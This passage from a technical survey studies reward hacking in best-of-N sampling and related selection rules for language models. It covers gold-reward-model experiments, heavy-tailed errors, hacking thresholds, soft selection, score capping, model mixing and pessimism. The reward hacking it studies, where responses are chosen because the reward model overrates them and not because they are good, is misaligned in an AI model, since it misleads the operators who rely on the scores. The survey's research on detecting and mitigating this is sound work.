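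Response D has this role in the worked example. The last column of the table shows the alternative from the first section, where D really is excellent: its true reward is 1.0, and C's is 0.467.

| N | Chance of returning D | Proxy reward | True reward | True reward if D is excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.382 | 0.372 | 0.352 |
| 4 | 0.039 | 0.592 | 0.553 | 0.491 |
| 16 | 0.149 | 0.774 | 0.626 | 0.552 |
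| 64 | 0.474 | 0.895 | 0.420 | 0.720 |
| 256 | 0.924 | 0.985 | 0.061 | 0.959 |

C is nine times as likely as D, so the first few samples help mostly by producing C. True reward peaks at $N = 14$. After that, further samples mainly replace C with D as the chosen response, and from $N = 77$ onwards best-of-N does worse than a single draw.

If D is excellent, the same rule with the same scores never chooses a worse response as samples are added. The proxy reward is identical in both cases, so an operator who watches only it can't tell whether more samples help or hurt.

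### The gold reward model experiments

Finding the peak for a real system requires the true reward at many values of $N$, which would take a great many human judgements. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. They sampled 100,000 pairs of responses from a language model and labelled the response with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of these pairs, then ran best-of-N with each proxy and measured the gold score of the responses it chose.

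The gold score first rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, the square root of the divergence from the reference model, the curve that fitted best-of-N was

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d).$$

$R$ is the gain in gold score over the reference model, $\alpha$ is the initial slope, and $\beta$ determines how quickly the gains turn into losses. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$, where the divergence is four times as large. Since the divergence of best-of-N grows only with the logarithm of $N$, the decline can be very gradual. If the gain peaks at 64 samples, then by the usual formula for the divergence it reaches zero at about 890,000 samples.

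Gao and colleagues chose this curve using data up to $N = 1{,}000$, and it then successfully predicted the results up to $N = 60{,}000$. The coefficient $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxies got larger. More training comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

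Gao and colleagues suggest that independent noise makes $\alpha$ smaller than the slope of the proxy reward, and that the $\beta$ term comes mostly from responses unlike the training data. Noise of the kind in the formula for $\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u]$ could not have produced the decline, because it never reverses the relation between score and quality. But they reached this explanation by elimination, without testing individual responses. The experiment also compares the proxy only with another reward model, the gold model, so it leaves out any difference between the gold model and what people want. They warn, too, that correlations between reward models might make the results unrepresentative.

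Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with newer models to find out how the peak depends on the amount of training data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies between 0.6 and 4 billion. They start from a simplified theory with independent, normally distributed true rewards. A policy with divergence $K$, based on $M$ comparisons, can then gain at most

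$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward and $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit from the data has a simple explanation. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and reveal nothing about the rest. The best anyone can do is pick the best of the roughly $2pM$ relevant ones, and the maximum of that many normal variables grows with the square root of the logarithm.

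The theory might fail in practice because real reward models generalise to responses outside their training data. To test it, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons ($M$) and measured the highest gold score over all $N$ up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this score, compared with 80.3% for a line in $\sqrt{M}$. A line in $\log M$ did nearly as well, at 99.0%, and $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit clearly better than $\log M$ only for the larger proxies. Under either fit, returns to data diminish quickly. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

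### Heavy-tailed errors

Even when errors are independent of quality, the chance of extremely large errors matters. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies this by distinguishing between light and heavy tails. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$. The normal distribution has a light tail. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

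Their result about selection concerns the average true reward of responses whose proxy reward is at least $t$, as $t$ grows. These are exactly the responses that rewind-and-repeat returns, and best-of-N with a large $N$ is similar. They assume that

- the true reward $V$ and the error $X$ are independent, and $V$ has a finite mean;
- $X$ is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than having a heavy tail, which means that when the sum of two independent draws is huge, one of them usually accounts for nearly all of it;
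- the tail of $V$ is lighter than that of $X$ by more than a factor of $t$ (formally, $t^p \Pr(V > t)/\Pr(X > t)$ goes to zero for some $p > 1$).

The average true reward then falls back to $\mathbb{E}[V]$, the reference model's average. An extremely high score almost always comes from a huge error on an ordinary response, so selecting for it does not raise the average true reward. If the tail of $X$ instead falls faster than every exponential, and $V$ is independent of $X$ and has a finite mean but no upper bound, the average true reward grows without limit.

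Kwa and colleagues also show that a small KL divergence does not protect against heavy tails. If the proxy reward has a heavy tail and a finite mean under the reference model, some policies have an average proxy reward as high as you like and a divergence as close to zero as you like. One such policy raises the probability of scores above a threshold $t$ to $c/t$. This adds at least about $c$ to the average score, because each of these scores exceeds $t$, while the divergence goes to zero as $t$ grows. The proof doesn't require $V$ and $X$ to be independent. If the true reward has a light tail, such a policy is also no better than the reference model in the limit. This result proves only that bad policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely produce other policies. They also prove that the true reward of the KL-penalised optimum grows without limit as the penalty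 goes to zero, if $V$ and $X$ are independent with light tails, $V$ has no upper limit and the proxy reward has a continuous distribution.

To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 short texts from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, and so did the scores of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on random tokens. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to classify. A sample of this size gives little information about much rarer responses, so they also searched directly for token sequences with high scores. The sequences they found had only modest scores and were extremely unlikely under the language model. A policy that used the best of them 1% of the time would move more than 13 nats from the reference model and gain less than 0.03 in average reward.

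If errors have light tails and are independent of quality, true reward should not decline, but Gao and colleagues found that it did. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality. In a footnote, they give an example where the error has a light tail and averages zero at every level of quality. True reward follows a standard normal distribution, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when true reward is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The highest scores all come from mediocre responses with large errors, so the average true reward of the selected responses falls back to zero.

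In the independent cases, selection at worst brings true reward back to the reference model's average. In the worked example, true reward falls far below that average of 0.372, to 0.061, because the only response the reward model overrates is also the worst one. All rewards in that example lie between 0 and 1, so heavy tails are not the cause.

### Measurements with current reward models

Reward models have improved a great deal since 2022. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports strong best-of-N scaling for its eight models, which have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and were trained on 26 million curated comparisons. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) tested several of these models at large $N$ in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. They used an existing collection of responses to mathematics and programming problems, with 10,000 responses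 for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. All the problems have checkable answers, so the true reward is whether the answer is correct.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for four reward models, first on all problems and then on the problems where reward hacking occurs.

| Reward model | All, N = 32 | All, N = 8,192 | Hacking cases, N = 32 | Hacking cases, N = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
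| Skywork V2, 1.7B | 32.6 | 37.3 | 15.8 | 3.7 |
| Skywork V2, 4B | 33.1 | 37.5 | 25.2 | 17.9 |
| Skywork V2, 8B | 33.5 | 39.5 | 15.7 | 4.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 31.5 | 34.3 | 19.0 | 5.7 |

Average accuracy rises at every doubling of $N$ for all four reward models. An operator choosing one $N$ for all problems would see no reason to stop before 8,192, apart from the extra compute. Accuracy does fall on some problems, but gains on others outweigh this in the average. Yano and colleagues selected the problems in the last two columns because they showed a decline, so some decline there is inevitable. The results at 8,192 also depend heavily on a handful of top-scoring responses per problem, because each pool contains only 10,000 responses.

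Yano and colleagues explain why more samples help on some problems and hurt on others by comparing the scores of correct and incorrect responses. Best-of-N succeeds if the highest-scoring correct response outscores the highest-scoring incorrect one. Going from one sample to two raises accuracy if a random correct response outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time. As $N$ grows without limit, accuracy depends on which group has more of the extremely high scores. Accuracy can therefore rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall steadily.

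Suppose both groups have normally distributed scores, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ for correct and wrong responses and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$. The highest of $n$ scores is roughly $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$, so the mean matters most at first and the spread matters most later. If correct responses have the higher mean but wrong ones have the wider spread, the wrong ones catch up after about $n^\star$ samples, where

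$$\log n^\star = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c - \mu_w}{\sigma_w - \sigma_c}\right)^2.$$

This rough estimate ignores how many of the responses are correct, and it is extremely sensitive to the spreads. If the means are one point apart and $\sigma_c = 1$, the crossover comes at about 7 samples when $\sigma_w = 1.5$, but at about 270,000 when $\sigma_w = 1.2$, which is far more than anyone is likely to draw. Two experiments with similar reward models could therefore differ, with an early decline in one and none in the other.

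Yano and colleagues found that in 71% of cases, correct responses had a higher mean score and wrong ones had a wider spread, a combination that leads to an eventual decline under this model. Average accuracy still rises, possibly because many crossovers lie beyond 8,192 samples. The scores are also often skewed towards low values, so part of the wider spread comes from wrong responses with very low scores, which are never chosen.

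Other measurements also show no decline. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) compared several ways of scoring mathematical reasoning. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy levelled off at a small $N$. With the weaker MetaMath-Mistral-7B, it kept increasing, because small samples often contained no correct answer for a reward model to find. But Huang and colleagues report that accuracy rose and then fell on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a reward model called OASST. The value of $N$ at which reward hacking starts depends on the problem, the language model and the reward model.

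### How well can best-of-N do with the right N?

Huang and colleagues give guarantees that need no assumption about the shape of the errors, only their mean squared size $\varepsilon^2$ under the reference model. Write $\hat J(\pi)$ for the average proxy reward of a policy and $\pi^{(N)}$ for best-of-N. The regret then splits into three parts:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi^{(N)}) = \big[J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^{(N)})\big] + \big[\hat J(\pi^{(N)}) - J(\pi^{(N)})\big].$$

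Best-of-N can do worse than the good policy if the reward model underrates the good policy's responses, if the $N$ draws contain nothing that scores as well, or if the reward model overrates the response that best-of-N returns. As the earlier sections showed, the average error on a policy's responses is at most the square root of the product of its coverage coefficient and $\varepsilon^2$, and the coverage coefficient of best-of-N is at most $N$. The reward model therefore overrates best-of-N's responses by at most $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$ on average. By the same argument, it underrates the good policy's responses by at most $\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}\varepsilon^2}$ on average, which is a smaller bound if $N$ exceeds $C^{\pi^*}$.

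Their Theorem 3.1 covers rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$. If $N$ is at least a constant times $C^{\pi^*}\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)$, then up to a constant factor the regret is at most

$$R_{\max}\,\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

The fraction is the error from drawing too few samples. It is large when the reference model rarely produces good responses, and it shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. The square root is the error from relying on the reward model to score increasingly rare responses, and it grows with $N$. Because both terms depend on $N$, changing $N$ to reduce one increases the other.

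Ignoring logarithms and constants, the two contributions to regret are equal when $N = (C^{\pi^*}/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, which gives a regret of about $(C^{\pi^*}\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$. For a fixed coverage coefficient, this regret is proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. The limit for every selection rule is proportional to $\varepsilon$, which is smaller when $\varepsilon$ is small. If the reward model's typical error falls by a factor of 1,000, the guarantee for best-of-N improves by a factor of only 100.

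Theorem 3.2 shows that better analysis could not remove this gap. A bad case can arise when a worthless response has probability $1/N$ and the reward model overrates it by $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$, provided that this is within the range of rewards. This adds $\frac{1}{N} \times N\varepsilon^2 = \varepsilon^2$ to the mean squared error, so the reward model still meets its error limit. But $N$ draws include the response about 63% of the time, and if its inflated score is the highest, best-of-N returns it, with regret on the order of $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$. Response D is this construction at $N = 100$.

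Small values of $N$ avoid this problem but have another. In some cases, too few samples don't give any rule enough information to compete with the good policy, and the regret is at least of order $1/N$. Combining the two kinds of case, Huang and colleagues prove that for every $N$ there is a task on which best-of-N has a regret of at least about $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, up to logarithms, even though the reference model covers good responses well. The hard task can depend on $N$. This is a worst-case result, so best-of-N may do much better on a particular task.

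Best-of-N does better if the reference model meets a stricter condition, which limits the *uniform* coverage coefficient $C_\infty^{\pi^*}$. The coefficient $C^{\pi^*}$ is an average of the ratio $\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, and $C_\infty^{\pi^*}$ is the largest value of that ratio for any response. Both are 11.1 in the worked example, because the good policy always returns response C, but they can be very different. Suppose the good policy nearly matches the reference model, except that it gives one response with probability one in a thousand instead of one in a million. The average coefficient is then about 2, and the uniform one is 1,000.

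Theorem 3.4 states that for $N \geq C_\infty^{\pi^*}$ the regret is, up to constants, at most

$$R_{\max}\, e^{-N/C_\infty^{\pi^*}} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

The regret from drawing too few samples now falls exponentially with $N$, as rejection sampling shows. Rejection sampling can accept each draw as a sample from the good policy with overall probability $1/C_\infty^{\pi^*}$, so the chance that all $N$ draws are rejected is at most $e^{-N/C_\infty^{\pi^*}}$. A much smaller $N$, about $C_\infty^{\pi^*}\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)$, is therefore enough for a given error, and the regret is at most about $\sqrt{C_\infty^{\pi^*}\varepsilon^2\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}$. Apart from the logarithm, this bound is proportional to $\varepsilon$, like the limit for every rule.

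Huang and colleagues expect the uniform coefficient to be far larger than the average one for most language models, which would make this guarantee weak. The guarantee also still includes the term $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$, so too large an $N$ is still harmful. Choosing $N$ well requires knowing the coverage and the size of the error. Huang and colleagues note that in practice it may be impossible to know the $N$ at which the chosen response starts to get worse, especially for an individual prompt.

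## Is it enough to limit how hard the reward is optimised?

The simplest remedies for reward hacking keep the reward model's scores and optimise them less. An operator can draw fewer samples, favour the highest-scoring ones less strongly, cap the scores, or mix the reward model with other models. In the worked example, best-of-N reaches its highest true reward, 0.626, at 14 samples. But we found that sample count by using the true rewards, which an operator doesn't have.

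### The hacking threshold

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines reward hacking for any selection rule with one adjustable setting $\theta$, such as $N$. Raising $\theta$ must increase both the average proxy reward and the KL divergence from the reference model. Hacking occurs if there is some value $\theta^\dagger$ beyond which true reward is always lower than at $\theta^\dagger$. The hacking threshold is the setting where true reward peaks.

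To find out when such a peak exists, return to the line from 0 to 1 that orders responses by proxy reward, and let $q(u)$ be the average true reward at point $u$. The average true reward of best-of-N is then

$$V(N) = \int_0^1 q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du.$$

Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four shapes for true reward: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise (which they call "reward grokking"), or fall throughout. They tell which applies from the slope of $q$ at the lowest and highest scores. Reward hacking corresponds to $q$ sloping up at the lowest scores and down at the highest.

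Their theorem states that the expected true reward of best-of-N changes direction at most once as N grows, for any bounded true reward. This is too broad. Suppose true reward is 1 for responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy reward and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. Expected true reward then rises to 0.61 with 3 samples, falls to 0.05 with 45, and rises again to 0.63 with 1,000.

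Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a version that holds: $V(N)$ cannot change direction more often than $q$ does. If $q$ rises to a single peak and then falls, $V(N)$ does the same, although its peak may already be at $N = 1$. The reason lies in the value of one more sample,

$$V(N+1) - V(N) = \int_0^1 u^N (1-u)\, dq(u).$$

A new sample changes the result only if it outscores all the earlier ones. The factor $u^N(1-u)$ is the probability that the earlier samples all fall below $u$ and the new one above it, and it is largest at $u = N/(N+1)$. Whether the hundredth sample helps or hurts therefore depends mainly on how true reward changes around the 99th percentile. If $q$ has a single peak, an operator can safely stop at the first $N$ where another sample brings no gain.

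### Best-of-Poisson and HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues also propose a new rule, Best-of-Poisson. It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, samples one more response than that number, and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. The aim is to approximate the exponential rule with a single setting that can take any positive value. If rewards are uniformly distributed, as percentiles are, the point returned has density

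$$(\mu u + 1)\,e^{\mu(u-1)}.$$

At equal average reward, the divergence of Best-of-Poisson exceeds that of the exponential rule by at most 0.007 nats. The excess for Best-of-N is also small, at most about 0.02 nats, so the main benefit of Best-of-Poisson is finer control over how hard the reward is optimised. In the worked example, Best-of-Poisson reaches a true reward of 0.622, almost the same as best-of-14.

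HedgeTune is their algorithm for finding the hacking threshold. It treats $N$ as a continuous number and looks for the point where the slope of $V(N)$ is zero:

$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,(1 + N\log u)\,u^{N-1}\, du = 0.$$

HedgeTune takes a set of responses with both proxy and true rewards. It converts the proxy rewards to percentiles, replaces the integral with a sum over the responses, and solves the equation numerically. It doesn't need the language model's probabilities.

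One of their toy examples can be solved by hand. True reward is proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$, so it is highest at the 92nd percentile and zero at both ends. $V(N)$ is therefore proportional to $N/\big((N+12)(N+13)\big)$, which peaks at $N = \sqrt{156} \approx 12.5$. If the best response has a true reward of 1, the average true reward is 0.19 for a single draw, 0.68 at $N = 12$ and 0.32 at $N = 80$. But when $q$ has several peaks, the equation can have several solutions, and some of them are local minima of $V(N)$.

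For soft best-of-N, HedgeTune fixes $N$ and adjusts $\beta$. A smaller $\beta$ moves probability towards the higher-scoring candidates, which helps as long as those candidates also tend to have higher true reward. The best $\beta$ is where the average covariance between score and true reward reaches zero, with each candidate weighted by its probability of being chosen. Khalaf and colleagues warn that their guarantee of a single turning point doesn't extend to soft best-of-N, and that the calculation can be numerically unstable.

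### Does a setting carry over to new prompts?

In their first experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post. They made the proxy reward equal the true reward except among the top summaries, where they reversed the relation. They scored each method by how often its chosen summary's true reward beat a random summary's by at least 10%. Even when they reversed the relation for only the top 5% of summaries, soft best-of-N with the best $\beta$ improved on best-of-N's score by 10% from about 50 samples onwards.

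A second experiment followed the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. It used 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, and proxy reward models with 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. Hacking was worse when the proxy had less training data or when a quarter of its labels were random noise. Where hacking occurred, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen $\beta$ reached the same peak true reward as best-of-N, then stayed almost flat as $N$ grew. In some runs, the proxy was misleading from the start, so a single draw was best. In others, true reward fell or stayed flat at first and rose only at large $N$, so stopping at the first decline would have missed the later gain.

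This experiment had about 10 million true rewards only because a gold model supplied them. In practice, Khalaf and colleagues suggest labelling a sample once with a language model as judge, or with a reward model that needs too much compute to run on every query. They report no test on prompts held back from the tuning, so their results show that good settings exist, but not that a setting found on some prompts works on others.

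Gui and colleagues ran such a test. They used public data with 32 responses per prompt for 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, 65 combinations in all. For each combination, they used half the prompts to check whether the top-scoring eighth of responses was less accurate than average. If it was, they chose a cap on $N$ from the same prompts and measured its effect on the other half.

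Only six of the 65 combinations had this problem, all on a programming benchmark. On those six, the cap and a soft rule based on the ranks of the scores each raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points over best-of-32. Over all 65 combinations, the gains were 0.9 and 0.7 points, respectively.

So a setting can carry over to new prompts from the same task, but it may not carry over to another task or reward model. On the programming task, one reward model worked best at $N = 2$ and three others at $N = 1$, while for most combinations of task and reward model there was no reason to stop before 32. The data also cannot rule out a decline beyond 32 samples, because a small group of overrated responses has little effect until $N$ is large enough that one is likely to be sampled.

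### A softer choice

Soft best-of-N limits drift even when the operator draws too many samples. Aminian and colleagues prove this for rewards between 0 and 1. A response gains most if it scores 1 and the other $N-1$ samples score 0. Its probability then rises by a factor of $N/(1 + (N-1)e^{-1/\beta})$, so

$$D_{\text{KL}} \leq \log\frac{N}{1 + (N-1)e^{-1/\beta}}.$$

This bound never exceeds $1/\beta$, however large $N$ becomes. It is loose. For soft best-of-16 at $\beta = 0.2$, it gives 2.68 nats, while the actual divergence in the worked example is 0.50 nats. As $\beta$ falls to zero, the bound becomes $\log N$, which is weaker than the usual bound for best-of-N.

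They also bound the regret, measured against always returning the truly best response. Let $C_t$ be the coverage coefficient of that policy, and $C_p$ the coefficient for always returning the response with the highest proxy reward. With rewards expressed as percentiles, the regret is at most

$$\varepsilon_\beta\big(\sqrt{C_p} + \sqrt{C_t}\big) + \sqrt{2\log\left(1 + \frac{C_p - 1}{N}\right)} + \beta\log C_t,$$

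$$\text{where}\quad \varepsilon_\beta^2 = \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{(\hat r(y) - r^*(y))^2/\beta}\big].$$

The three terms come from errors in the reward model, too few samples, and the softness of the choice. When $\beta$ is large, $\varepsilon_\beta^2$ is close to the mean squared error. As $\beta$ falls to zero, it approaches the largest squared error on any response. Best-of-N is this limit, so it avoids the softness term, but its bound depends on the reward model's worst mistake. Best-of-N has the better bound when the reward model makes no mistakes, but a softer choice can have the better one when the model is usually accurate and sometimes badly wrong.

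A smaller upper bound on regret does not prove that the regret itself is smaller, and these bounds are often too loose to be informative. For example, if the highest-scoring response has a probability of 1%, then $C_p = 100$. The first term alone then exceeds 1, the largest possible regret, unless $\varepsilon_\beta$ is below about 0.09.

Aminian and colleagues' experiment fits the theory. They generated responses to adversarial prompts with a model of 1 billion parameters and had another language model judge their harmlessness. With a weak reward model, best-of-N got worse at large $N$, and soft best-of-N reduced the damage. They conclude that smoothing helps most when the proxy is poor. But these differences were small, since all scores with the weak reward model lay between about 0.48 and 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the strong reward model, scores rose above 0.8.

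Softening had limited success with robots too. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026) tested soft best-of-N with 75 candidate actions on 60 cases, repeating each ten times. No single temperature gave both the most tasks completed safely and the fewest constraint violations under every type of scoring error. The paper calls soft best-of-N "a modest mitigation".

In the worked example, softening protects against a badly chosen $N$ but lowers the best achievable result. The exponential rule's true reward gets no higher than about 0.53, at $\beta = 0.17$, because D still has a 16% probability there. A larger $\beta$ would make D rarer, but it would also move probability from C to B and A. Best-of-14 reaches 0.626 because 87% of the time its samples don't include D. With 256 samples, however, best-of-N falls to 0.061, while soft best-of-N at $\beta = 0.17$ still gets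 about 0.53.

### Capping the score

A cap removes the advantage of extremely high scores. In the worked example, capping the proxy reward at 0.8 makes C and D tie for the highest score. If ties are broken at random, best-of-N then returns C nine times as often as D, and true reward rises steadily with $N$ towards 0.72. This is better than best-of-14, and no value of $N$ is too large. But a cap of 0.5 would make B tie too and limit true reward to 0.544. And if D really is excellent, the cap of 0.8 limits true reward to 0.52, whereas best-of-N without a cap would approach 1.0.

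*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies which bounded reward works best for the exponential rule. The paper treats the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which the first player commits to a reward between 0 and $B$ and the language model responds by following the exponential rule for that reward. The bound limits reward hacking because the divergence from the reference model can't exceed a constant times $B/\beta$.

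In their example, a model gives a politically left-leaning response with probability 0.9 and a neutral one with probability 0.1. The user values these at 1 and 2. At $\beta = 1$, using the user's own values as rewards raises the probability of the neutral response only to 0.23. Using rewards of 0 and 3 instead raises it to 0.69, which increases the user's average value from 1.23 to 1.69.

The best bounded reward gives $B$ to every response whose value is above a threshold and 0 to every response below it. Making a response more likely raises the policy's average value exactly when the response's value is above that average, so the threshold must equal the resulting policy's average value. Wang and colleagues estimate the threshold separately for each prompt from ten sampled responses.

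In the worked example with $B = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the threshold is 0.79. C and D get the same reward, and true reward is 0.70, compared with 0.53 for the ordinary exponential rule. But at $\beta = 0.18$ the threshold rises to 0.83, above C's score, so only D gets the full reward and true reward falls to 0.10. The theory assumes that the proxy reward is what the user values, so it does not account for this kind of error. Wang and colleagues note that the hard threshold can be too sensitive, and in practice they replace it with a smooth curve.

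They tested the smooth version in guided decoding, where the reward steers the choice of each token. The table shows Qwen3-8B's average reward on questions from Reddit with each of the two methods described earlier. Without guidance, the average was 2.95.

| Reward used | ARGS | Controlled decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.26 | 3.10 |
| Plain cap | 3.29 | 2.96 |
| Smooth threshold | 3.40 | 3.37 |

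The plain cap brought little or no benefit. Wang and colleagues explain that the cap stops the reward from distinguishing the best responses from merely acceptable ones. These results come from the same reward model that guided the decoding, so GPT-4 provides a more independent check. On average, GPT-4 rated the threshold method's responses as good as or better than those produced with the original reward in 67% of comparisons. Since ties count as full successes, two equally good methods would also score above 50%.

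### Tempering and mixing models

The reference model's own probabilities can also help to identify responses like D. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, add an exponent $\alpha$ to the exponential rule:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\alpha}\, e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}.$$

With $\alpha$ above 1, the rule favours responses that have high probability under the reference model. In the worked example, suppose we pick the sample with the highest value of $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + 8\,\hat r(y)$. A, B, C and D then score 0.9, 3.1, 4.0 and 3.4, so the rule picks C whenever it is sampled, and true reward approaches 0.8 as $N$ grows. If D is excellent and C is worth only 0.467, the rule with the same weights still picks C, and true reward approaches 0.467. The operator therefore needs true rewards to set the weights.

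SLOP, a "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool", extends this to several models. Each model scores every sample, and SLOP takes a weighted sum of the scores, with one weight per model. A weight can be negative, which is useful if a model is wrong more often than chance. The algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the average true reward on prompts for which true rewards are available.

One experiment paired a vision-language model with an artificial reward model of adjustable accuracy on multiple-choice science questions. The team calibrated the weights on 200 questions and tested them on 4,041 others. A version equivalent to HedgeTune, with $\alpha$ fixed at 1 and no negative weights, ignored the reward model once its accuracy fell to about 40%, roughly the level of random guessing. With negative weights, SLOP could still use such a reward model by treating its choices as probably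 wrong.

In a second experiment, four small language models scored solutions to school mathematics problems, again with 200 problems for calibration and 1,119 for testing. The table shows percentage accuracy, averaged over 20 to 200 samples. The best-of-N column uses the best scoring method for each reference model.

| Reference model | Single draw | Best-of-N | SLOP, random choice | SLOP, highest score |
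|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 60.1 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 64.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 83.9 | 84.3 |

Always taking the highest combined score beat choosing at random in every row, so the improvement did not come from a softer choice. The three weaker models gained between 1.4 and 3.4 points over best-of-N, and the strongest gained nothing. The calibrated weights worked on new problems from the same benchmark but differed greatly between reference models. The weight on Gemma's score, for example, ranged from −9.4 to 4.7, so the weights need to be recalibrated when the reference model changes.

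Adding models helps less when they make the same mistakes. In a simplified theory with two possible answers and normally distributed scores, four models that are each right 69% of the time reach 84% together if their errors are independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they reach only 74%, and adding more such models cannot raise accuracy above 76%.

### One setting for many prompts

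Calibration usually finds the setting with the highest average true reward over a collection of prompts, which may suit few of them individually. Suppose half of an operator's prompts resemble the original worked example and the other half resemble the version where D is excellent. The first kind does best with 14 samples and the second with as many as possible. The best single setting for both is $N = 25$, which gives 0.601 on the first and 0.588 on the second, an average of 0.594. Choosing $N$ separately for each kind would raise the average to about 0.81. The same conflict appears in Yano and colleagues' results, where accuracy fell on some problems while the average rose.

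Adjusting the rule to each prompt can help if the prompts differ in something observable, such as the spread of their scores. The two kinds of prompt here have no observable difference, so a prompt-specific threshold like that of the Stackelberg method would be the same for both, as would any temperature chosen from the scores alone.

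## How can pessimism be built into the choice among samples?

A selection rule has to return a response even when it has no way to check whether a high score is deserved, as with response D. Under pessimism, a principle from offline reinforcement learning, the rule gives a high score less weight when little evidence supports it. The best-known form of pessimism in test-time alignment is the algorithm InferenceTimePessimism, which penalises drift from the reference model with the chi-squared divergence instead of the KL divergence.

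### Learning from fixed records

Offline reinforcement learning studies how to choose actions using only a fixed set of records. A hospital, for example, may have data on past treatments and their outcomes but can't try a doubtful treatment on new patients just to see what happens. In the simplest version, the multi-armed bandit, each of several actions, called arms, gives a random reward. The learner sees some past choices and their rewards, then has to commit to one arm.

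Choosing the arm with the highest average reward in the records can fail when some arms appear only a few times, as *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) shows. Suppose that one arm always gives a reward of 0.5, and that every other arm gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. Nearly all the records are of the good arm, and a few of the others appear only once. If one of those gave 1, its recorded average is 1 and the rule picks it. The paper proves that, for any number of records from 500 upwards, there is a problem on which this rule gets almost 0.3 less reward per choice than the best arm would, even though the best arm supplies over 90% of the records.

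Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call the cause a spurious correlation, because the same data determine both the errors in the averages and the choice of arm. This is the optimiser's curse again, and it is worst when some arms have far fewer records than others.

The pessimistic remedy is to subtract a penalty that is larger for arms with fewer records. Rashidinejad and colleagues choose the arm with the highest value of

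$$\hat r(a) - b(a), \qquad b(a) = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2|\mathcal{A}|/\delta)}{2\,n(a)}},$$

where $\hat r(a)$ is the average payment from arm $a$, $n(a)$ is its number of records, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of arms and $\delta$ is a small probability of error. With ten arms and $\delta = 0.001$, the penalty is 0.07 for an arm with 900 records and 2.23 for an arm with one. The good arm then scores 0.43, and the lucky arm scores −1.23. Jin and colleagues point out that this is the reverse of what works when a learner can experiment. Algorithms for that setting add a bonus to poorly known actions, because trying them yields information. An offline learner gets no such information, so the sign flips.

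A short argument shows why the penalty works. Suppose that every average is within $b(a)$ of the arm's true value $r(a)$. If $\hat a$ is the chosen arm and $a^*$ the best one, then

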